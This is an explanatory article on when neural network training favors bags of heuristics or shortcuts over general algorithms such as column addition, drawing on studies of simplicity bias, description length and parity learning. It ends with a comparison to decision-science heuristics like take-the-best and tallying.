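# When training loss favors heuristic shortcuts over general reasoning algorithms

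## Heuristics, general algorithms and training loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks can reach the same low loss in different ways. One may carry out a general procedure like those taught in textbooks, while the other relies on a collection of simple rules that happen to work on the training examples. They can perform equally well until they receive inputs unlike those examples. Which kind of network results from training depends on the examples, the network's design and the loss itself.

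### Training a network

Training repeats the same steps many times. The network turns a batch of examples into outputs, and a program computes the loss by comparing those outputs with the right answers. Backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines backpropagation as the algorithm that implements gradient descent in neural networks. Gradient descent replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The largest networks have trillions of weights, according to the glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026), so nobody chooses the resulting procedure by hand.

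When a network outputs probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. The loss on an example is 0 if the right answer got probability 1, 0.69 if it got 1/2, and 4.6 if it got 1/100. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps lowering the loss.

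Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. In next-token prediction, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. For an addition problem, the model may add column by column and keep track of carries, as in the transcripts that *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) analyzes.

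Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later, such as when a network trained on two-digit sums is given five-digit ones.

### Three ways to add two numbers

Suppose a network trains on sums of two-digit numbers, such as 47 + 38. There are 8,100 such problems, counting both orders.

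A model trained on addition could store a table of the sums it has seen. This is memorization, which means storing the answers to particular cases in the training data, or the parameters of those cases. The table gives 85 for 47 + 38 only if that problem was among the examples.

A network could also add 47 and 38 using heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation, uses only part of the relevant information, and is right on some inputs but not all. One rule uses the last digits: 7 + 8 ends in 5, so the sum ends in 5. Another uses the tens digits to put the sum between 70 and 88, because 40 + 30 is 70 and two units digits add up to at most 18. A third rounds the problem to 50 + 40 = 90, which puts the true sum between 80 and 98. No single rule gives the answer, but only 85 satisfies all three. Each rule would raise the score of every answer it allows, and the network would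 output the answer with the highest total. A bag of heuristics is a set of many narrow heuristics that together produce the answer, with no single procedure behind them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this phrase for the mechanism it found behind arithmetic in several language models, and contrasts it with both memorization and a robust algorithm.

The three rules cannot decide between 71 and 81 as the answer to 47 + 34, because they don't determine whether the units column produces a carry. The same tie occurs whenever exactly one of the two units digits is 5 or more, unless the digits add to nine. This accounts for 40 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits. A network that splits its probability evenly between the tied answers has a cross-entropy of 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.28, and if it breaks the ties at random it gets 80 percent of all problems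 right. Training can lower that loss without finding column addition. Forty more rules, each specifying whether one of the tied pairs of units digits produces a carry, bring the loss to zero.

The third way is column addition. Starting with the units, you add each column, write down the last digit of the sum, and pass any carry to the next column on the left. This is a general algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task, up to a stated limit of size or steps. It too consists of simple rules, the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, but it combines them differently from the bag. It repeats the same step at every column, using the result of the step before, whereas the rules in the bag act in parallel and each has to be stored separately in the weights.

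A complete table, the enlarged bag and column addition all reach a training loss of zero on two-digit sums, so the loss does not favor any of them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution over another when both fit the data equally well.

A shortcut is a heuristic that fits the training data by relying on a pattern that may not hold elsewhere. For example, if no problem on a worksheet involves a carry, adding each column separately always gives the right answer, but the same method gives 75 for 47 + 38 instead of 85. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its current use in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks were all caused by shortcuts. One network that appeared to recognize cows failed when the cow wasn't on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly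 by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and taking into account how common pneumonia was there.

Their own demonstration used images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, and a standard network learned to use position. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance. They point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have learned this shortcut, so the network's design supplied the inductive bias here.

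### Cases that strain the definitions

A table of all 100 single-digit sums is pure memorization. But if the task is to add single digits, the table gives the right answer for every input, so it meets the definition of a general algorithm. Column addition uses the same table at each column.

Column addition that works only up to ten digits poses the opposite problem. It covers 10²⁰ pairs of numbers, far more than any network could store individually, but fails on almost all pairs of whole numbers. The definition allows for this with the phrase "up to a stated limit". Some limit is unavoidable because a network has finitely many layers and weights. A model's capacity for a task is the hardest instance that a model of its size can solve exactly with some setting of its weights.

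Finite evidence cannot show where such a limit lies, or that there is none. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke defined an operation, "quus", that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well.

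Barman and his co-authors then tested small language models on sums longer than those in training. SmolLM-135M, trained on numbers of up to six digits, got 95 percent of such sums right, 16 percent with one or two extra digits, and none with three or four. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, with extra information about which digits belong to the same column. Its accuracy fell from 92 percent to 73 and then 34 as the sums got longer. The researchers note that longer sums test both whether a model can represent a longer numeral and whether it can apply the rule to it. The drops therefore do not prove that the models lacked a procedure within the trained range.

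The rule for last digits can be a heuristic or a general algorithm, depending on the task. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the rule is exact for numbers of any length. That makes it a general algorithm for finding the last digit of a sum. For addition it is a weak heuristic, since a tenth of all possible answers share any given last digit.

In each of these cases, the computation stays the same, but whether it counts as a general algorithm depends on the range of inputs or on what counts as the task. Whether a network "has the algorithm" therefore has no answer until someone states the range. Even then, the difference between heuristics and an algorithm is one of degree. The enlarged bag of heuristics is exact on two-digit sums, and its rules lie somewhere between a table with 8,100 entries and a single repeated step. A useful rough measure is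 how many separate things a solution must store compared with how many inputs it gets right. Geirhos and colleagues accept a similar element of choice when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Telling the solutions apart

The standard check on a trained network is its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that training did not use. This check detects an incomplete lookup table. In *Assign and Add* (2026), small transformers trained on different fractions of 3,481 possible addition pairs, and they answered unseen pairs correctly only after training on about a quarter of all pairs. A pure lookup table would have failed on unseen pairs however many other pairs it stored.

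Held-out accuracy, however, barely distinguishes a good bag of heuristics from an algorithm. If two procedures give different answers on a small fraction of in-distribution inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most that fraction. The fraction can be very small, as it is for some heuristics for addition. A column passes on an incoming carry exactly when its two digits sum to nine, a property that *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses to group 32-digit test problems. For random digits this happens one time in ten. A rule that works out the carry into each column using only the four columns to its right fails only when those four columns each sum to nine and a carry arrives from further right. On random ten-digit sums that happens in fewer than 3 problems out of 10,000, so the rule will usually get a perfect score on a held-out test of 1,000 problems.

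One way to tell the candidates apart is to test them on inputs where their answers differ. For 1,234,567 + 8,765,433, column addition gives 10,000,000 and the four-column rule gives 9,900,000. One such problem is more useful for this than thousands of random ones. In image recognition, Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same approach, which they call cue conflict, using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin texture.

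*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data equally well. One was that valid strings have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other was that they nest properly. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings. The networks were then tested on strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, the simplest being ")(". Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected most. A small third group classified them by the first symbol alone. That heuristic would have mislabeled half of the invalid strings in the training data, so these networks evidently did not use it there, and it appeared only on the unfamiliar strings.

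Different procedures can give the same output for every input, so outputs alone can't always show which one a network uses. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) give the example of 2x + 2, which can be computed by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 to x and then doubling. They tried to tell such procedures apart by how fast a trained network learns related tasks. This limit matters less for the choice between heuristics and a general algorithm, because a heuristic that never fails on the stated range is as good as the algorithm there.

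The other kind of test changes something inside the network and measures the effect on its output. Researchers use it to find a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. In ablation, they switch a component off or replace its activity with an average. In activation patching, they run the network on one problem but insert a component's activity from another. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues gave a model "226 − 68 =" with one component's values taken from "21 + 17 =" and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. A component that shifts them strongly takes part in the calculation.

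Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, varying only the random starting weights, until every network sorted perfectly. Then they removed the second layer's attention. Some networks still sorted without error, while the accuracy of the rest dropped to about zero. The networks that needed the second-layer attention could also sort much longer lists. The others failed on longer lists, and even on short lists of consecutive integers, which random sampling almost never produces.

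When the same researchers trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that did not need the second layer did better on long lists. The researchers therefore needed both tests, removing a layer to identify a network's solution and using longer lists to find out which solution still worked. Interventions can also mislead when researchers try them only on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues made every attention component in their networks spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6 percent on average, while accuracy on the unfamiliar strings rose substantially in some networks and fell substantially in others.

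## Three ways the loss can favor a heuristic

On two-digit sums, the enlarged bag of heuristics ties with column addition because both fit every training example, so the learner's inductive bias decides between them. Column addition fits better than the smaller bag, which lacks the forty carry rules, but the learner may have to trade that better fit against greater difficulty in representing or learning it. Finally, a small network may be unable to carry across a hundred columns. If so, and if hundred-digit sums make up much of its training data, a heuristic has the lowest loss the network can attain.

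Anyone who wants a network to learn the algorithm needs to know which of these applies. More data of the same kind can resolve a trade in the algorithm's favor, but it doesn't break a tie if the heuristic also fits the new examples, and it doesn't help if the network can't reach the algorithm.

### Ties and simplicity bias

When two solutions would reach the same loss, the one that lowers it first has a large advantage. In a yes/no task with cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the right answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. At the start of training, p and the slope are both about 0.5. Once a heuristic has raised p to 0.99, the slope is 0.01, and the push toward any other solution is fifty times weaker.

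Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple functions. Researchers had long used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "simple" precisely and showed that this bias can also do harm. Each of their inputs had 50 features, any one of which was enough to classify every example. In one feature, the two classes lay on either side of zero, so a single cut separated them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

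To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 banded features at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The result was the same with 249 banded features. When the researchers removed the single-cut feature before training, the same networks learned the banded ones from the same number of examples and classified everything correctly, so neither network size nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning the banded features.

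They repeated the test with pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them classified 95.4 percent of the photographs correctly when trained only on photographs. Combining several networks didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples.

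*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this 2020 experiment. It returns to the stacked pictures and reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs when the analysis takes the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. The complete lack of response in 2020 may therefore reflect standard training more than the limits of what such networks can learn.

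It is also unclear whether the bias is toward simplicity itself. *Position* (2026) reviews studies in which networks first learned how class averages differ, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. But it also warns that the bias may really be toward patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data, and that simple patterns may just happen to be common. The banded features do not fully separate these explanations, because more examples support the simpler rule. A single cut through zero sorts all the examples, whereas each cut between two bands sorts only some of them.

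### The trade in numbers

A trade needs a common currency for fit and cost. The minimum description length principle supplies one. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a model first, and then whatever corrections its predictions need. With N examples, the length of the whole message is

L + N × ℓ,

where L is the length of the model's description and ℓ is its average cross-entropy loss. The principle selects the model with the shortest total. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

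A heuristic usually has a shorter description (L), and an algorithm usually has a lower loss per example (ℓ). The algorithm gives the shorter message once the number of examples, N, exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in ℓ. Suppose a shortcut for a yes/no task is right on 99 percent of examples and, being calibrated, gives each of its answers a probability of 0.99. Its loss is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056 nats per example. Suppose the algorithm is always right, with a loss of zero, but takes 10,000 nats more to describe, a little under two kilobytes. Its message becomes the shorter one after 10,000 / 0.056, or roughly 180,000, examples.

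| Shortcut is right on | Loss per example (nats) | Algorithm has the shorter total above | Exceptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 31,000 examples | 3,100 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 180,000 examples | 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 0.0079 | 1.26 million examples | 1,300 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none |

The result depends on how many examples the shortcut gets wrong, shown in the last column. The algorithm takes longer to describe, so the loss favors it only when its better predictions on those examples save more than the extra length. In the middle rows, that takes one or two thousand of them. The more accurate the shortcut, the more data is needed to accumulate that many. If the shortcut is never wrong, both fit the data equally well, and the loss favors the shorter description with any amount of data.

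A network can also keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. This hardly changes the total, because specifying which 1 percent of the examples are exceptions also takes about 0.056 nats per example. But the training loss falls to zero, so the loss alone no longer distinguishes this network from one that has learned the algorithm.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in another experiment, where the single-cut feature was right on only 95 percent of examples and each of the other features, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied on the single-cut feature alone and got 94 to 95 percent of test examples right. They got 98.4 to 99.9 percent of training examples right, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but none led the networks to use the banded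 features.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks switch solutions where the formula predicts. The task was to decide whether a colored handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the shape always gave the answer and the color agreed with it in 75 percent of images. Small networks relied on color when they had few training images and on shape when they had more. The researchers then varied how well each feature predicted the answer and how complex it was. Across the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual, though, and networks used some of both features near the crossover.

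In another version, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so predictions from shape could be right at most 85 percent of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 arbitrary watermarks, and watermark and color together determined the label. With enough images, the networks stopped using shape and memorized the watermarks. More data favors the solution that fits best, which can be a long list of special cases.

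The high correlation is weaker evidence for a preference for short programs than it may seem, because Marty and colleagues measured L from learning curves rather than code length. They trained the same kind of network on one feature at a time and added up the extra loss it incurred before it had learned that feature. A "short" solution in this sense is one that the network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that the learning curves for each feature alone predict which feature the network relies on when both are present.

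### What gradient descent leaves out

The formula is a model of training. Plain gradient descent follows the slope of ℓ and does not use L. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights, but a long list of rules can have small weights.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, examined a case in which this difference matters. They took a simple formal language, a set of strings that an exact rule defines, and a network that could represent the rule perfectly. The perfect solution was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on weight size, but it was an optimum when they used description length as the objective instead. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect solutions. Standard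 training moved the networks away from these solutions, with or without weight penalties, while the description-length objective selected them over approximations.

What a network learns depends on how easily training can reach a solution as well as on how the objective ranks it, so changing the objective isn't always enough. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) derives a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can use. The objective favored a compact, hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find solutions of that kind.

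### How easily a network extracts a feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

Each example in their artificial data contained two hidden numbers. The sign of the "core" number matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and the sign of the "shortcut" number matched it equally often or less. The researchers multiplied each number by its own scale factor and spread it over an input of 100 values. A larger factor made a number more available without making it more informative. The best possible classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier would.

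When both numbers predicted correctly 90 percent of the time, networks relied too heavily on the one with the larger scale. The bias persisted when the shortcut was correct only 85 percent of the time but 64 times larger, and adding layers strengthened it. A standard image network showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two numbers, favoring the larger shape even when its color was the less accurate predictor.

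The scale matters because a larger input changes the output more for the same change in a weight, so gradient descent learns to use it sooner. This cannot be the whole explanation, because linear networks also learn to use the larger input sooner, yet they ended training with little bias. Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that two-layer networks have the bias when they use ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, but not when they are linear. Description length, taken as the length of a program, does not explain the bias. The same rule, a single cut at zero, works for both numbers, and multiplying one of them by 64 does not make its rule any shorter.

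*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it agrees with the label more often, so the two properties are harder to separate in a trained network than in the design of an experiment. In a set of bird photographs with two shortcuts, the measure also missed the one that the network learned later. Outside artificial data, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of trade in images where texture matters most. The networks used a few low-frequency components, which are broad, gradual changes across an image, although the many components that carry fine detail predicted the label better.

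In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) applied the two terms to features whose difficulty can be set exactly. Each feature was a parity over a hidden half of its bits, positive if an odd number of those bits were 1. Parities over more bits are harder to learn. One data set combined five short parities, each right 60 percent of the time, with a longer one that was always right. If the short parities' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 68 percent of the time. Transformers and MLPs both reached about 99.9 percent accuracy on 8,000 training examples. But in most versions they struggled to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more, so their training accuracy must have come largely from memorization.

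Paren then drew new examples at every step, which made memorization impossible. The MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse than before. This shows that preventing memorization isn't always enough to make a network learn the reliable feature. The comparison between MLPs and transformers doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

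### When the algorithm is out of reach

In a trade, the algorithm has the lower loss on each example, and with enough examples this outweighs its disadvantages. But if the model cannot run the algorithm on many of its training examples, the heuristic can have the lower loss. Suppose that on a yes/no task, a model can run the algorithm on 60 percent of the examples and has to guess on the rest. Its average loss is 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.28. A calibrated heuristic that is right on 95 percent of all examples has an average loss of about 0.20. More data cannot help the algorithm here, because each new example adds to the heuristic's lead on average.

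A model with room for both could lower its loss further, to about 0.08, by using the algorithm where it can and the heuristic everywhere else. The heuristic fully replaces the algorithm only when the two compete for the same limited weights and layers.

Errors in the inputs can also give a heuristic a lower loss than the general algorithm, even when the model has ample capacity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from clean bit strings, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained networks on the corrupted strings. In one task, the label was a majority vote among 4 of 30 bits, and each bit had a 32 percent chance of flipping. The best predictor for the corrupted strings was a different function that gave one of the two answers most of the time. Transformers typically failed to learn the majority rule.

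The same researchers also built a case in which the true rule and a simpler function had almost the same error on damaged strings. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the output if flipped. Transformers learned the simpler function, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, memorized the training data. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity to the loss, transformers learned the true rule, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. The penalty did not work for the majority vote at any of the many strengths they tried. Adjusting the inductive bias can change which function a network learns when the two have nearly equal loss, but it has little effect when the loss clearly favors the wrong one.

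### The argument that training should find the program

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) defends the idea that deep learning works because it amounts to a practical search for simple programs that explain the data. This idea supports a serious argument that heuristics should lose to general algorithms in the long run.

1. A general program is shorter than a list of rules that fits the training data equally well.
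2. Among solutions that fit, training favors those with short descriptions.
3. Training can reach the short program in the time available.
4. Therefore training ends with the general program.

The premise about short descriptions has a plausible mechanism. A simple solution leaves many weights free to vary without changing what the network computes, so it takes up a larger region of possible weights, which training is more likely to enter and stay in. There is also evidence for the conclusion. Small transformers trained on addition with wraparound, like the hours on a clock, first memorize their examples and much later switch to a trigonometric procedure that works on all pairs. Furman attributes that switch to weight decay and says it is unclear how far the explanation extends. Paren found that both transformers and MLPs could learn a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an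 eighth of all possible strings, even though memorizing them would have given the same training loss.

The premise that the general program is shorter fails when a few rules cover the data. Suppose each rule takes 50 nats to describe and the program takes 10,000. If 40 rules cover every training example, the list takes 2,000 nats, and a preference for short descriptions selects the list. The program is shorter only when the data require more than 200 rules, and whether they do depends on how varied the examples are. Sometimes the shortcut is the program with a step removed. On the worksheet without carries, adding each column separately is column addition without the carrying, so it takes less to describe, and the same preference selects it.

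The preference for short descriptions is also only approximate. Scaling up a feature makes networks rely on it more, even though this doesn't shorten any rule, and training on standard objectives can move a network away from a compact, perfect solution it already has.

Parity shows how the premise that training reaches the program in time can fail. Specifying an 18-bit parity means picking which 9 of the 18 bits count. With 48,620 possibilities, this takes about 11 nats, plus a fixed amount for describing what a parity is. Memorizing 2,400 yes/no labels takes far more, about 1,660 nats. Yet when Paren trained transformers on 2,400 examples of such a parity, they got 99.3 percent of the training examples right and 53.7 percent of the test examples, barely above chance. With 80,000 examples, they were still at chance on the training data after 10,000 steps. Training for ten times as many steps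 on the same amount of data brought them to 100 percent on both training and test examples, so the model was able to learn the short program but took a long time to do so.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has identified eight of the nine relevant bits predicts the label no better than one that has identified none, so gradient descent has very little signal to follow. In the earlier studies that Paren reviews, the number of training steps for a parity of k out of n bits grows like n to a power proportional to k. One more relevant bit adds only about ln n nats to the description but multiplies the training time.

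Furman concedes the point in the discussion below the essay and adds a more extreme case. Cryptography relies on pseudorandom functions, which short programs can compute but whose outputs look random. If gradient descent could learn these functions quickly, it could break the cryptography. An idealized learner that considered every possible setting of the weights would easily find both pseudorandom functions and parities.

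In a bag of heuristics, by contrast, each rule lowers the loss as soon as the network learns it, whether or not the others are in place. Some algorithms share this advantage. A network learning column addition can get the last digit right before it can handle carries, then learn sums with a single carry, then sums with longer chains of carries. Each stage lowers the loss and supplies part of what the next one needs, so gradient descent can build up the full procedure in steps, which it cannot do for parity.

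## When simple decision rules predict better than complex models

Decision science, the study of how people and organizations make choices and predictions, has found that on many real prediction tasks, rules that ignore most of the information predict new cases better than statistical models that use all of it. This is a stronger case for heuristics than in earlier sections, which treated them as at best a simpler substitute for a general algorithm. If this finding also holds for neural networks, a network that has learned heuristics may be making good use of its data.

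Unlike addition, these tasks have no known procedure that always gives the right answer. Having a university is evidence that a city is large, but some small cities have one. The alternative to a simple rule is therefore a more complex estimate rather than a general algorithm.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Both rules decide which of two objects has more of something, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They use cues, which are single pieces of information about each object, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. In the simplest case, a cue is 1 or 0, and a 1 points to the larger value.

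Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), consists of three rules:

1. Search: go through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that differs between the two objects.
3. Decision: choose the object for which that cue is 1.

The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of training pairs in which the cue, used alone, picks the right and the wrong object. Pairs with the same cue value on both sides do not count. Suppose 50 pairs consist of one city with a top-league team and one without, and the city with the team is larger in 45 of them. The cue then has a validity of 0.9.

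Tallying counts the cues in favor of each object, chooses the object with more, and guesses if the counts are equal. Using it requires learning only which way each cue points.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose that city A has a top-league team and nothing else, while city B has no team but has everything else on the list:

| Cue, most valid first | Weight | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league soccer team | 8 | 1 | 0 |
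| Regional capital | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| University | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Airport | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cues in favor | | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 8 | 7 |

Take-the-best stops at the soccer team cue and selects A. A weighted sum with the weights shown also selects A, by 8 to 7, while tallying selects B, by three cues to one.

With these weights, the weighted sum gives the same answer as take-the-best for every pair of cities. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones (8 > 4 + 2 + 1, 4 > 2 + 1, 2 > 1), so the later cues can never outweigh the first cue on which the cities differ. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. If the first weight were 5 instead of 8, city B would have the higher weighted sum, 7 to 5, but take-the-best would still choose city A.

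People compare written numbers as take-the-best does, by the first digit that differs. In binary, the first digit is enough to show that 1000 is larger than 0111. Take-the-best is therefore a general algorithm for comparing binary numerals of equal length, although it is a heuristic for comparing cities.

### Comparisons with regression and machine learning

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared both rules with multiple linear regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that minimize the squared error on the training data. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, fits each method to one part and tests it on the other.

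Regression was the most accurate method on the data used for fitting and the least accurate on new data. Take-the-best got 71 percent of the new comparisons right, tallying 69 percent and regression 68 percent. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues before deciding, while the other two methods used every available cue, an average of 7.7. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at talks to guess the result beforehand. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed it would win.

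A lead of three points over plain regression is modest, and regression is not a strong competitor when data are scarce. Chater and colleagues (2003) therefore tried more powerful methods for comparing city populations. They used a three-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, two methods that compare each new case with stored examples, and C4.5, which builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when trained on up to 40 percent of the cities. With larger samples, the complex methods did better.

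Brighton (2006) objected that Chater's group had tested the methods on all the cities, including those in the training sample. This favors methods that memorize, and the advantage grows with the size of that sample. If 40 percent of the cities are in the training sample, about 16 percent of all pairs consist of two training cities, but at 80 percent, about 64 percent do. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

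Gigerenzer and Brighton's published learning curves from this reanalysis show a linear perceptron (essentially logistic regression), nearest neighbor, two tree-building methods and a variant of take-the-best, but not the three-layer network. They write, however, that neural, example-based and tree methods perform very similarly on such tasks. A later chapter, *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), shows curves for four tasks, including house prices and mammal lifespans. Take-the-best beat nearest neighbor and both tree methods at most or all sample sizes.

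Another analysis of the house prices found that the advantage disappears with more data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, compared take-the-best with linear regression on 22 houses, which form 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better after training on 20 pairs, but regression did better after 100. They chose pairs at random, so each house appeared about nine times in 100 training pairs. When they instead tested on objects that were absent from training, the overall pattern in their simulations stayed the same but the heuristics did slightly better relative to regression, so the comparison depends partly on how new the test cases are.

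The broadest test is that of Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, who used 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects each. They increased the training set one pair at a time and never used an object twice, so every pair was fresh evidence. With very few pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate method. With half of the objects in the training set, the order was different:

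| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART (decision trees) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

The complex methods now led take-the-best, but by less than half a point. This may be partly because many of the cues here were numerical, so the first cue nearly always determined the prediction. In the 1999 study, Czerlinski's group had reduced every cue to 0 or 1.

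Şimşek and Buckmann also worked out why tallying needs so few examples. Suppose a cue points the right way in a proportion p of cases, and e is the probability that the learner has inferred its direction correctly. The learner then decides a new case correctly with probability

p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e).

After one example, e equals p, so a cue that is right 80 percent of the time gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Three examples raise this to about 74 percent, and the maximum is 80 percent. For a cue of any strength, one example gives at least about 83 percent of the maximum accuracy.

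### Bias and variance

A method can fit old data worse and still predict new data better because prediction error has several sources. Imagine training the same method on many different samples of the same size. Bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions scatter around their average from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. For squared error, the expected total is

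error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the long-run average temperature on a certain date is 12 degrees, and readings in individual years vary around it with a variance of 9. Always guessing 10 gives a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Averaging n past readings gives no bias and a variance of 9/n. The fixed guess is therefore better than an average of two readings, which has a variance of 4.5, but worse than an average of three, which has a variance of 3. Noise in the next reading adds 9 to the expected squared error of either method.

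In a similar example, Gigerenzer and Brighton generated 30 noisy temperatures from a cubic curve and fitted polynomials to them. A quadratic cannot match a cubic exactly, so it is biased, but it predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10. The degree-10 polynomial was right when averaged over samples, but the fitted curve varied greatly from one sample to the next.

Take-the-best must owe its success to lower variance rather than lower bias, because practically all of its competitors can reproduce any pattern of choices that it can make. To find out how, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that also decides by the first cue on which the options differ but orders the cues differently. After choosing the most valid cue, the greedy version discards the training pairs that this cue decides, recomputes the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, and repeats.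 This ordering accounts for dependencies between cues, which take-the-best ignores, but on the city task it lowered accuracy to about the level of the complex methods.

They then built two artificial environments in which they knew the true relationship between cues and values. In the "binary" environment, each object's cues are the binary digits of its value, so with three cues an object worth 5 has the cues 1, 0 and 1. The cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Take-the-best makes no mistakes here if it has the cues in the right order, but it still predicted worse than the greedy version.

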